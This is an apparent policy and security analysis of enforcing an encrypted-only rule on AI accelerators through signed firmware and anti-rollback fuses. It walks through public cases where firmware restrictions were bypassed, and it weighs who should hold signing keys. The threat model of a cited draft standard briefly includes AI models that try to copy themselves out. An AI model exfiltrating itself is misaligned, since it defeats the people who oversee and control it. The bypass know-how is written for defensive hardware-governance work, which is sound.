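A draft security standard for AI companies, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), already requires accelerators to run only signed firmware. The standard covers Security Level 5, which is intended to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre companies.

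The draft's requirement applies to accelerators in the enclaves that hold the most sensitive model weights. They must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker has full control of the host, and must check the signature with keys embedded in the hardware during manufacturing. This rules out a design that trusts whatever key arrives with the firmware. Thiergart and colleagues justify the requirement on the grounds that firmware implements all the other protections. An attacker who could alter it could turn off memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths. The same reasoning applies to a guard on an accelerator's links, since altered firmware could let the links carry plaintext again.

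The draft also requires accelerators to store boot measurements, so that a remote party can verify which firmware started. It further requires them to run only signed workload code. Secure boot on current GPUs doesn't go that far, since it covers firmware but lets customers run their own kernels. Thiergart and colleagues consider today's products inadequate on this point. They write that code verification on Blackwell depends on the server processor's protected environment rather than on the accelerator.

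Thiergart and colleagues' draft aims to protect the AI company that owns and runs the accelerators from intruders. They consider state operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, as well as insiders and AI models that try to copy themselves out. The company wants the signature check to work, and it guards the building and vets the staff to keep attackers away from the hardware.

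The firmware requirement would still make sense if the owner were hostile. A signature check gives the same result whoever supplies the file, and the draft already assumes that an attacker may control the host. The rule on workload code would be much less useful, because the company approves its own workloads and could sign a forbidden one. The physical protection would hinder inspectors instead of the owner, because the owner's locked building would keep inspectors out while the owner's engineers worked on the chips undisturbed.

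Customer demand may still help anyone who wants an encrypted-only rule. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and urge AI companies to press their suppliers early. If large customers demand accelerators with embedded keys and firmware that the host can't override, manufacturers will have a commercial reason to build much of what the rule needs. Those customers would not be demanding a ban on plaintext, though. The firmware that Nvidia has already shipped works over plaintext links and carries a valid signature, so even a perfect signature check would accept it unless the chip could also reject older versions.

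## How do fuses stop a return to older signed firmware?

A firmware signature doesn't expire. If Nvidia released firmware that refused unencrypted links, an owner who had kept an earlier release could reinstall it and get plaintext links back. Engineers call this a downgrade or rollback.

A version number that only goes up is more selective than revoking the key that signed the old releases. Revoking the key would also reject any good releases signed with it, and each accelerator would still need a permanent record of revoked keys. Nvidia could instead write an expiry date into each signed file, but the accelerator would then need a clock that its owner can't set back, and a whole fleet could stop working on the same day if an update came late.

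### The version test

The maker gives each release a security version, v, and each device holds a minimum, m. The device runs a release only if its signature is valid and

v ≥ m

The security version is separate from the release number that customers see. For example, Nvidia's manual for the management controller on its data-centre switch trays shows firmware numbered 88.0002.1132 and a minimum security version of 1. The maker raises v only when it wants to be able to block older releases, so many releases can share the same v.

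Nvidia's most detailed public description is *Ratcheting*, part of the guide to its DRIVE OS software for chips in cars. *Ratcheting* explains that v sits in the signed header of each firmware file. An owner therefore can't edit v without invalidating the signature, and the device can read v before running any of the code. If v is too low, the device abandons the start-up and goes into recovery. Petrie and Aarne describe a test in which v must exceed the stored value, which has the same effect if the device stores m − 1.

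The device has to store m where the owner can't reset it to an earlier value. Rewritable memory on the board would not work, because the owner could copy its contents before an update and write them back afterwards. An anti-rollback fuse is a bit inside the chip that starts at 0, and once a pulse of current changes it to 1, neither the owner nor the maker can change it back.

Such bits can't count in ordinary binary. To go from 1 (written 01) to 2 (written 10), the chip would have to reset the last bit to 0. Chips therefore count the burned fuses:

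0000 → 0001 → 0011 → 0111 → 1111

This is called thermometer coding, and N fuses allow only N increases. After the last one, m stays at its maximum and the maker can't lock out any more releases. The DRIVE chips have 32 of these fuses for their first bootloader. They would last less than three years if Nvidia used one a month, or sixteen years if it used two a year. It makes sense to save them for serious flaws, and a flaw in the encrypted-only rule would surely be serious enough.

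DRIVE chips also have a second set of fuses, which Nvidia burns on the production line and which software can't change. Nvidia sets these only once, so ordinary binary works, and seven fuses can hold any number from 0 to 127. The chip adds the two values to get its minimum:

m = m_factory + m_field

An accelerator maker could blow fuses at the factory to set m high enough that new accelerators refuse every firmware release without the encrypted-only rule. Accelerators already sold would still depend on updates in the field.

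### A worked example

Suppose a maker has signed three releases. Release 1 (v = 1) lacks the encrypted-only rule. Release 2 (v = 2) has the rule, but a flaw lets some plaintext through. Release 3 (v = 3) fixes the flaw.

| Fused minimum | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | What an owner who wants plaintext can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | Runs | Runs | Runs | Install release 1 and use any plaintext link |
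| m = 2 | Refused | Runs | Runs | Install release 2 and use the flaw |
| m = 3 | Refused | Refused | Runs | Nothing, unless release 3 has a flaw too |

The fuses provide the protection, not the installed release. An accelerator running release 3 with m = 1 enforces the rule today, but its owner can go back to release 1 at any time.

If the maker ships the repair with v = 2, either by mistake or to save a fuse, releases 2 and 3 have the same security version. The accelerator then accepts both at m = 2 and refuses both at m = 3, so release 2 can return even on an accelerator whose owner has installed every update. The maker could correct this by publishing the repaired code again as release 4 with v = 3, but each accelerator would stay exposed until it had installed release 4 and burned the next fuse.

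A device that never gets an update stays at m = 1, because release 1 will not burn the fuse that would block it, and the maker has no other way to reach the chip. Since fuses can only prevent a return to older firmware, getting an owner to update takes some outside pressure, such as a licence that demands a minimum version.

### Which code performs the test

On DRIVE chips, the permanent code in ROM compares the versions before it starts the first bootloader, which then repeats the check on itself. For the firmware of the chips' Falcon controllers, Nvidia's guide describes only a self-check and lists the check by the loading code as "to be determined".

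A self-check is weaker because it depends on the old release refusing to run. Release 1 might have no such check, and nobody can add one to copies that owners already have. Even if it has one, a bug in the old code might let an attacker take control before the check runs. To protect the encrypted-only rule, each boot stage should check the next stage's version before starting it, beginning with the ROM. If an existing accelerator's ROM doesn't do this, a firmware update can't add the check there.

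### When to burn the fuse

*MID-030*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for embedded devices from the American research organisation MITRE, describes two ways of raising the minimum firmware version. The ROM can raise it automatically at a reset, once the new firmware has passed its signature checks and loaded successfully, or the device can wait for a separate command. In both cases, the device should first confirm that the new firmware works.

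Burning a fuse too early is risky because the new release may turn out to be bad. Nvidia had this problem with its HGX boards, which carry a server's GPUs and the switches between them. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, HGX Hopper firmware 1.6.0 had a fault that could make a GPU disappear from the bus during start-up in Protected PCIe mode, and customers who use that mode should install 1.7.0. If 1.6.0 had raised the minimum version as soon as it ran, affected customers couldn't have gone back to an earlier release while waiting for a fix. Requiring a successful start before burning the fuse might not have helped, because a GPU could have started in its ordinary mode and failed only after somebody switched it to Protected PCIe.

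An accelerator can recover from a bad release by installing a later one with the same or a higher v, as long as it can start far enough to do so. The most dangerous bug is therefore one in the update code. The maker can limit the damage by trying a release on a few devices before burning fuses everywhere. In a fleet of 16,000 H100s at $30,000 each, a trial on 1% would put about $4.8 million of hardware at risk instead of $480 million.

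If the device burns the fuse too late, its owner has time to reinstall the older firmware. With a 30-day grace period, for example, the owner can reinstall release 1 on day 29. Release 1 contains no instruction to burn the fuse on day 30, so the accelerator stays at m = 1 indefinitely. A grace period therefore lets an owner who wants plaintext links keep them permanently, although it is reasonable for a customer who wants the update and is worried about bugs.

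An encrypted-only accelerator should probably burn the fuse before the new firmware first opens a link. The firmware could test itself in the restricted start-up state, burn the fuse, and only then accept working data. This would catch a release that doesn't start, but it would miss bugs that appear only under a heavy load, so the maker would still need trials.

Burning a fuse can also fail. Before a DRIVE chip burns one, its bootloader checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature. If any of these is unsuitable, the chip continues starting up without burning the fuse and tries again next time. That is sensible in a car, where cold weather shouldn't stop the engine computer from starting. But a data-centre owner controls the power and cooling, so they could prevent an accelerator with the same policy from ever burning the fuse. It would be safer for the accelerator to stay in restricted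 start-up until the fuse had burned.

If malicious software could burn fuses freely, it could raise m above the version of every existing release, leaving the device with no firmware it could run. On DRIVE chips with their security mode enabled, the bootloader locks the fuses before it hands control to the operating system. An accelerator could also cap m at the security version of the signed firmware it is running.

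### Recovery images

A power cut during an update can leave a device with an incomplete firmware file, so many devices keep a spare copy. Arm's *Programming model* for firmware updates has one location for the image in use and a second that may hold an image for recovery. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes servers that automatically replace damaged firmware with a protected "golden" copy.

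The main American guidance on this subject is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-193. It sets out how a computer should protect its firmware, detect unauthorised changes and recover from attacks. Regenscheid's 2017 draft named graphics processing units among the devices whose firmware matters. It focused mainly on attacks that damage firmware and leave a machine unusable, perhaps permanently. It recommended that a device be able to restore its firmware after damage, or when someone forces a recovery through an authorised mechanism.

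Anti-rollback fuses can conflict with recovery. Suppose an accelerator has release 3 in its main slot, release 2 in its spare slot, and m = 3. If release 3 becomes corrupted, the version test also rejects release 2, and the accelerator has nothing to run. The designer could exempt the spare image from the test, but then an owner could return to release 2 by deliberately corrupting release 3.

DRIVE chips avoid the first problem by waiting for both copies. They can hold two complete sets of boot firmware, called chains A and B, and the bootloader raises the minimum only as far as the older one allows:

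m_new = min(v_A, v_B)

With release 3 in chain A and release 2 in chain B, m rises only to 2. Once chain B also has release 3, m can rise to 3. This guarantees a working spare, but an owner can keep the minimum at 2 indefinitely by never updating chain B. An encrypted-only accelerator would therefore have to copy the new release into both slots itself before burning the fuse. Some data-centre hardware may already be able to do this. Nvidia enabled a feature called "background copy" for the root-of-trust chips in its DGX H100 servers, and the name suggests they copy new firmware into a spare slot.

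A smaller recovery image would also help. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* notes that the recovery image can be a limited version of the firmware that does little more than start an update, and that only authorised staff should be able to trigger it. On an accelerator, such an image could keep the arithmetic units in reset and the links closed to working data, so an owner who forced the accelerator into recovery would gain nothing. The image would still need its own security version, in case someone found a flaw in it.

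These complications may explain why general guidance doesn't always insist on rollback protection. An older NIST guideline on PC start-up firmware recommended it without requiring it, according to one of its authors, interviewed in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*. MITRE's *MID-026*, on firmware updates, calls rollback protection optional and warns that it "may complicate device processes". Both documents are for owners who want secure devices and can decide for themselves whether an old release is too dangerous to keep, but the encrypted-only rule can't leave that decision to the owner.

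### A counter for each controller

An accelerator runs many pieces of firmware, and a single counter for all of them would be awkward. Each increase would force the maker to reissue every piece with the new version number, and a flaw in a minor controller would use up fuses that the important ones might need later. DRIVE chips mostly use separate counters:

| Firmware on a DRIVE chip | Factory fuses | Field fuses | Highest possible minimum |
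|---|---|---|---|
| First bootloader and sleep-mode firmware (shared) | 7 | 32 | 127 + 32 = 159 |
| Processor firmware | 7 | 32 | 127 + 32 = 159 |
| First security Falcon | 3 | 16 | 7 + 16 = 23 |
| Second security Falcon | 2 | 16 | 3 + 16 = 19 |
| Video-decoder Falcon | 2 | 16 | 3 + 16 = 19 |

Separate counters let an owner mix old and new firmware. Suppose the maker fixes a flaw in the firmware of a Hopper GPU's Foundation Security Processor, which handles changes to the encryption mode, but raises the minimum version only for the GPU System Processor. The owner can then run the old, flawed release on the Foundation Security Processor with the latest firmware on the GPU System Processor, and both pass their checks. The maker has to raise the counter for the controller that had the flaw, and an auditor has to check every controller that can affect the links.

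A real server has quite a few firmware components to check. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* (2024), which covers the company's own complete servers, lists seven kinds of firmware on the tray that holds the GPUs, each with its own version number. They include the firmware for GPU start-up, the NVLink switches and the tray's management controller. Nvidia supplies them together in one package, so a customer sees a single update that takes about 12 minutes. Installing the package doesn't show that every component has also raised the minimum version it will accept.

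Giving every component its own fuses could become expensive. In a chipset with 40 cores, a counter of 16 fuses per core would take 640 fuses. DRIVE chips use fewer fuses for firmware that belongs to the carmaker or its supplier. A signed configuration file lists the minimum version of each component, and only this file has its own fuses. To lock out an old release of one component, the company signs a new file that raises that component's minimum version, then burns one fuse to lock out the previous file. An accelerator maker could use the same method for the less important controllers. But a flaw in the code that reads the file could defeat all the minimums at once, so the controllers that enforce the encrypted-only rule should probably keep their own fuses.

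### What Nvidia does in practice

The clearest public evidence of rollback protection on Hopper GPUs is a note in Nvidia's compatibility matrix. Nvidia writes that customers who run HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later with Secure AI, its name for confidential computing on these servers, can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier because this is "not supported".

The note could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that Nvidia won't help a customer who installs it. It doesn't mention fuses, and its condition fits a fuse poorly, since a fuse normally stays in force whether or not the customer uses confidential computing. Nvidia's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*, which cover a network card, are similarly vague. They describe a downgrade below version 40.45.1020 as "not supported", without a condition about the operating mode. If a guard processor replaced such a card,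 the processor's firmware would need rollback protection too.

Nvidia allows some downgrades, and its *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade". Operators need to downgrade when a new release causes trouble. A fused minimum still permits this, because a device can move freely among releases at or above that minimum. Giving a release a higher number therefore doesn't by itself prevent a return to the previous one.

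Nvidia's manual for the switch trays is more explicit. It defines the minimum security version as the lowest that anyone can install, and the trays keep a separate value for the management controller, the ordinary processor, a programmable logic chip and each of the two NVLink switch chips. Administrators can raise the minimum with one command and revoke signing keys with another. In the manual's example, the management controller's firmware may use only seven of the 64 key numbers. Nvidia doesn't specify whether the trays record these values in fuses.

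The two kinds of version number are easy to confuse in a later edition of Nvidia's manual. It says the basic update command ignores all firmware version checks and allows downgrades, though it advises administrators to use other software for most updates. The manual describes the minimum security version separately, so the root-of-trust chip may still refuse a release below that limit. The sample output also shows a setting called "irreversible config", which is switched off. The name suggests that the customer may have to turn it on before some of these limits become permanent, but the manual doesn't explain it.

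On Nvidia's DRIVE automotive chips, the manufacturer that buys the chip can choose to burn an opt-in fuse. The bootloader raises the minimum version in the field only if that fuse is burned, and according to Nvidia's guide, only software enforces this check. The ROM rejects old bootloaders whether or not the buyer opts in, so a minimum that Nvidia set at the factory still applies. But if the buyer never opts in, the field fuses stay unburned, and later updates don't block any additional versions. An accelerator maker that reused this design for the encrypted-only rule would have to burn the opt-in fuse at the factory, because the data-centre owner would have every reason not to burn it.

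## How have firmware restrictions held up when owners wanted them removed?

Owners of game consoles and graphics cards have attacked firmware restrictions for years, sometimes succeeding on every device of a model. Much of the public evidence comes from those products, and some comes from servers. Fuses can stop an owner from reinstalling older firmware, but they do not protect against a weakness in the current release or in the code that checks it.

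### What can go wrong while the fuses hold

| What goes wrong | Effect on an encrypted-only accelerator | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed code contains a flaw | The owner takes over a controller that enforces the rule, or finds a case in which it lets plaintext through | Small, memory-safe or formally verified code |
| Somebody changes a setting | Genuine firmware turns encryption off on request | Settings that the owner can't unlock |
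| The maker approves a release without the rule | The accelerator installs the release because its signature is valid | Tests and independent review before signing |
| Somebody steals or misuses a signing key | The owner gets altered firmware with a valid signature | Keys that stay inside dedicated hardware, and several people to approve each use |
| A physical fault disrupts the signature check | The accelerator runs unsigned firmware | Repeated checks and sensors |

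Memory-safe programming languages stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it, a mistake that attackers often use to take control. Formal verification goes further by having engineers write down exactly what the code must do, then prove mathematically that it does. Proofs take a lot of work, so they suit small programs such as a signature check. They also cover only what the engineers wrote down. A proof that the check accepts only valid signatures wouldn't reveal that a signed release had left out the encrypted-only rule.

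An H100's administrator can switch off its encryption mode without exploiting any flaw. Only a permanent setting, or one that needs the manufacturer's signature to change, would prevent this.

Repeating a signature check makes physical faults much less useful. Suppose a voltage disturbance makes the chip skip a check once in 1,000 attempts. If the chip checks twice, and the disturbance affects each check independently, the attacker needs about

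1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 attempts.

If an attacker restarts the chip every ten seconds, adding a second check raises the average time to a successful attack from under three hours to nearly four months. This estimate assumes that the two checks fail independently, but a skilled attacker might disturb both in the same way. Designers therefore add random delays between the checks, and sensors that reset the chip when its voltage looks wrong.

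These protections take up space on the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and doubts that the security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches* have enough room for them. Each block has about 40,000 transistors, which seems barely enough once designers add fault detectors and hide the chip's power consumption from eavesdroppers. The encrypted-only rule is easier to protect in this respect because the chip needs a few well-defended controllers instead of thousands of tiny security blocks.

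### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia tried to steer the new GeForce RTX 3060 to gamers by including a limiter that halved its speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency people could earn by repeating one kind of calculation on GPUs. The limiter is the closest precedent for an encrypted-only rule, because Nvidia used signed code to stop owners from doing something profitable with chips they had bought. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told journalists that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". The driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware had to complete a secure handshake.

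The RTX 3060's mining limiter lasted about a month. In March 2021, Nvidia signed and released a test driver that left part of it out. A spokesman, quoted in TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, said the driver had inadvertently included code for internal development. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the signature checks worked as intended. The cards accepted the driver because it was genuine. Nvidia withdrew it, but people already had copies, and the driver had no expiry date.

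Any RTX 3060 sold by then could use the driver, though Nvidia said it lifted the limiter only in some configurations. Smith doesn't say how many cards had been sold. He notes that the damage could have been worse, because the driver ran on Windows and industrial miners preferred Linux. Some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's PCIe connection.

Rollback protection couldn't have prevented this, because the faulty driver was the first for the RTX 3060 without the limiter. Nvidia could have blocked it afterwards by raising the minimum version, but only on cards whose owners then installed an update. Few miners would have done so voluntarily. Smith estimated that a card without the limiter earned about $5 a day, enough to recover its $329 list price in a little over two months.

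Nvidia responded by changing the cards it hadn't sold yet. From mid-May it shipped a revised RTX 3060 that had an updated limiter and needed a newer driver, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. Nvidia also announced, in Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have a limiter.

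The revised limiter took longer to bypass. By August 2021, mining software could run the limited cards at about 70% of full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software reached 100% on all but two of the limited models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The Polish website Benchmark.pl confirmed the result on an RTX 3080 Ti. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the card went from 85–88 million calculations a second to 117 million, although some owners of other models saw no improvement.

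The two remaining models had a third version of the limiter. NiceHash soon reached 90% on those as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. By 19 May 2022, people had partly or fully circumvented all three versions (Harmer 2022, *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*). Nvidia may eventually have dropped the limit itself, as Guru3D reports tests by two users in which a later official driver ran limited cards at full speed.

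The revised limiter still cost miners considerable income for about a year. A restriction that holds for a year could be useful to a regulator that mainly needs time. But once someone had written software to bypass the limiter, other miners only had to download it.

### A flaw in permanent code

In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra chips, including the one in the Nintendo Switch games console. A programming error in the chip's permanent start-up code let someone with physical access to the device run unsigned software. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports Temkin's view that every Switch made until then had the flaw. Nintendo had sold 17.79 million consoles by the end of March 2018, according to GamesBeat's *Nintendo Switch has sold nearly 18 million consoles, crushing 14 million target*.

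The error was a buffer overflow in a recovery mode that accepts input over USB before the chip has checked any signature. The code copied more data than the space set aside for it could hold, which memory-safe code would have prevented. An accelerator in restricted start-up also has to read its owner's messages before it has authenticated anyone, so the same kind of mistake could be just as serious there.

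No firmware release could fix the error, because the flawed code ran first. Anti-rollback fuses did not help either, since an attacker who controls the start-up code can skip the version check. According to Temkin, Nvidia could make small corrections to this code in the factory but not afterwards, so the error had to be fixed in a hardware revision.

Cisco (2018), which used one of the affected chips in its own products, protected devices already in use by issuing an update that permanently disabled the recovery mode. This worked because Cisco's customers wanted secure devices and so had a reason to install the update, unlike a Switch owner who wanted to run unofficial games. Before sale, an accelerator maker could likewise disable any recovery mode that the finished product doesn't need.

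Temkin had planned to publish the full details in June 2018, but brought the date forward when someone else made the flaw public. Another group, developing its own modified software for the Switch, appeared to be using the same flaw or a very similar one. When enough people want a restriction gone, a maker can't rely on the first discoverer's discretion to keep a flaw secret.

Threatpost reported that Nvidia told customers the flaw did not affect its GPUs or the newer Tegra X2.

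### A faulty signature check in server processors

Processors contain microcode, low-level instructions that determine how they carry out ordinary ones, and makers can correct it with signed updates. On AMD's server processors, which are used in data centres, the permanent code that loads these updates did not verify signatures properly, so a machine's administrator could load altered microcode.

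Google researchers reported the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, on 25 September 2024. AMD had a fix by mid-December, and the two companies announced it on 3 February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025). AMD doesn't say how many processors had the flaw, but it lists affected series from the EPYC 7001 to the 9005. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* describes that range as five generations of the underlying design, Zen 1 to Zen 5.

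A memory-safe language probably wouldn't have prevented the flaw. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) covers a companion flaw and attributes it to a weakness in the signature verification algorithm. Code that implements a weak algorithm correctly can still accept a forged signature. Cryptographers have to review the algorithm itself, and a formal proof helps only if its assumptions about the algorithm are correct.

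Unlike the Tegra flaw, this one could be repaired on machines already in use. AMD supplied new microcode and start-up firmware, which server makers passed on to customers. Some servers also needed an update that lets a cloud customer confirm the repair. For the newest server family, AMD gave a target date of April 2025, about seven months after Google's report. On the day of disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities.

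AMD rated the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10, a score that reflects the need for administrator access. That requirement hinders outsiders, but a server's owner already has administrator access and also decides whether to install the new start-up firmware. The repair therefore protects a cloud customer who checks for it, while an owner who wanted to keep using the flaw could skip the update. To enforce an encrypted-only rule, the guard would have to refuse to work with an unrepaired accelerator, which would help only while the accelerator still needed the guard.

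### Stolen signing certificates

Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reports that a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems in February 2022, then threatened to publish what it had taken unless the company removed the mining limiter. The group leaked the stolen files, including two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers and other programs.

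Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, which should have prevented their misuse. But Windows still accepted them for drivers, as HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* explains, and criminals were signing malware with them within days. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* traces this to Windows treating certificates issued before 29 July 2015 differently. Because the weakness lay in how Windows handled old certificates, the devices at risk are hard to count.

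The certificates identified Nvidia to Windows, and none of these three accounts mentions a stolen key for GPU firmware. Theft of that key would threaten the encrypted-only rule far more. Anti-rollback fuses wouldn't help, because whoever held the key could give altered firmware a higher security version than any genuine release.

Makers can keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without releasing the key. Someone who copies the company's files then doesn't get the key. An employee with access to the module could still use it to sign an unauthorized file, so the maker should require several people to approve each signature and keep a log that none of them can edit. These measures protect against thieves and rogue employees, but not against honest mistakes by the people who approve releases, like the one Nvidia made with its driver.

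The maker can catch that kind of mistake by testing the exact file it is about to sign. For an encrypted-only accelerator, it would try to use every link without encryption and confirm that the accelerator refuses, including after a reset and in recovery mode. The maker should also sign its internal development firmware with a separate key that customers' accelerators don't accept. If a development build leaked or was released by accident, it then wouldn't run on those accelerators.

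### How far the cases carry over to data centres

The risk shown by Nvidia's accidental release applies almost directly to data-centre firmware. Nvidia, which makes data-centre GPUs, signed a version of its own software that lacked a restriction it had advertised, and the signature check could not detect the omission. Data-centre firmware is written, tested and signed in the same way, and engineers need versions with the restrictions turned off for their own work.

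The later defeat of the limiter is weaker evidence. The limiter had to guess from a card's workload whether it was mining, and some miners got full use out of their cards by mining two cryptocurrencies at once. That suggests it reacted to a pattern that the owner could change. Refusing plaintext requires no such guess, because the accelerator only checks whether each packet has a valid tag. Part of the limiter also ran in a driver on the owner's computer, whereas the encrypted-only rule would be in firmware inside the accelerator. The limiter's history is a better warning about the guard itself, if the guard has to tell forbidden training from permitted training.

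Consumer products attract far more attackers than data-centre accelerators do. Millions of people owned a Switch, and some were skilled programmers who published what they found, but few hobbyists have an H100 to experiment on. A large AI company or a state can hire specialists and buy accelerators to dismantle, and it has good reason to keep a successful method secret. The makers and the public would therefore hear about fewer failures, so a lack of reported breaks would be only weak evidence that nobody had broken the accelerators. Four failures also can't give a failure rate, because restrictions that hold are rarely reported.

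Some evidence exists for the H100. Gu and colleagues scanned its control registers, the small memory locations that configure the GPU, with the access a hostile host would have. Turning on confidential computing cut the share of locations that returned a value when read from 7.94% to 0.02%. That still left 1,042 readable locations, and Nvidia doesn't publish what most of its registers do.

Gu and colleagues also recorded 1,588 types of command that the driver sends to the GPU System Processor. The channel encrypts the contents of each command but leaves most of the bookkeeping around it in plaintext. A hostile host could alter the bookkeeping and so might repeat, reorder or drop commands, which could be a problem for a guard that relied on them running once and in the right order. The researchers recommended encrypting the bookkeeping too, and reported their findings to Nvidia. None of this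 gets past secure boot or comes close to removing the encryption. But the gaps were in a security product on sale, and the researchers found them without access to Nvidia's source code for the GPU's controllers.

Problems in the host can also matter, because its processor protects the virtual machine that holds the keys. Gu and colleagues ran these tests on a server with AMD EPYC 9004 processors, one of the families with the signature flaw. A separate guard with its own keys would remove the dependence on the host processor.

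### One broken accelerator or a whole fleet

The cost of bypassing the rule on n accelerators is roughly

C(n) = F + c × n,

where F is the cost of finding a method and c is the cost of applying it to each additional accelerator. If the method takes a laboratory one week per chip, a fleet of 16,000 would need about 300 laboratory-years. Even with 100 laboratories, the owner would be at work for three years. If the method is a file that the owner can send over the network, c is close to zero, and the whole fleet may follow within a day.

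Ansari's three tiers of adversary differ in the methods they could use. Commercial actors, who want to escape licence costs or reporting duties, would mostly look for logical flaws such as weak secure boot. Well-funded non-state groups could also disturb a chip's voltage or study its power consumption to extract keys, though only on selected devices. States with specialised laboratories could open chips and edit individual circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips. The bigger danger from a state is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because it would be present in an entire production run.

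Ansari thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can, in principle, deal with the commercial tier. The four cases suggest that this is hard in practice. All of them involved systems that already checked signatures, and none of the attacks needed a special laboratory once someone had worked out the method or obtained the file. The attacks open to the weakest adversaries are therefore also the most likely to work on a whole fleet.

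A data-centre owner can also carry out an attack that needs physical access on a large scale. Using the Tegra flaw required handling each Switch, which protected Switch owners from attacks over the internet, but a data-centre owner can handle every machine. If a similar method took ten minutes per accelerator, ten technicians could apply it to 16,000 accelerators in about seven weeks of ordinary shifts, a modest cost compared with hardware worth $480 million.

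An expensive attack on one chip can also produce something that works on all the others. Temkin's method gave access to secrets stored in the Tegra's fuses. If every accelerator of a model shared such a secret, an owner could ruin a few chips to extract it and then use it on the rest. Giving each accelerator its own keys prevents this. The maker should also assume that somebody will eventually read the firmware, and design it so that reading the code isn't enough to defeat it.

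Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, much as nuclear inspectors do. This approach works better for attacks on individual chips, which may leave a broken casing or a drill hole for an inspector to find, than for firmware flaws. An owner who uses a flaw to run altered code doesn't have to touch the casing, and may be able to erase every sign of the change by restarting the machine.

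Baker and colleagues are more cautious than Ansari about security features inside the chip. They expect both these features and external devices such as network taps to remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress.

Baker and colleagues therefore treat the chip's own features as one of six layers of verification. The others are network taps, sensors for quantities such as power consumption, whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies' work. A firmware flaw could remove the chip's layer on every accelerator at once, but an engineer who had helped install the altered firmware on 16,000 machines could still report it. Baker and colleagues admit it is uncertain whether staff would do so, since that depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are.

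They also call for open, carefully vetted designs for secure boot and for organised attempts to break them before anyone depends on them. The AMD case supports this, because outside researchers found the flaw and reported it privately, and AMD had a repair ready for most of the affected processors before the public knew. Researchers who want to do the same for Nvidia's accelerators have less to examine, because most of the firmware that enforces their security is closed.

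## Who should be able to change the rule, and should part of it be fixed in hardware?

Signed firmware stops an accelerator's owner from removing the encrypted-only rule, but whoever holds the signing key can still remove it. Nvidia holds the key for its GPUs, so it could sign a release without the rule and give it a security version high enough to pass the fuse test. Accelerators would install that release like any other update.

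Whoever holds the key that signs firmware updates can loosen the rule much more easily than tighten it, because an owner who dislikes the rule will install an update that lifts it but not one that repairs it. The key holder can therefore end the rule for a whole fleet in a day, but needs some other way to make owners install an update that strengthens it.

### Four parties with a claim to the key

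The manufacturer knows the design and can write a fix faster than anyone else. But it wants to sell chips, so large customers can pressure it to drop the rule, and its home government may be able to order it to sign modified firmware.

Nvidia has argued publicly against this kind of control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025, chief security officer David Reber wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was responding to proposals for built-in controls that could disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge and consent. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that he cited as a warning the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption chips to which the authorities would hold spare keys. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports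 that Nvidia prefers security features in software that the user controls.

An encrypted-only rule differs from the controls Reber describes, because buyers would know about it and the accelerator would apply it without a remote command. However, Nvidia's objection probably still applies, because the owner couldn't switch the rule off and anyone able to remove guard processors from the approved list could stop accelerators from working.

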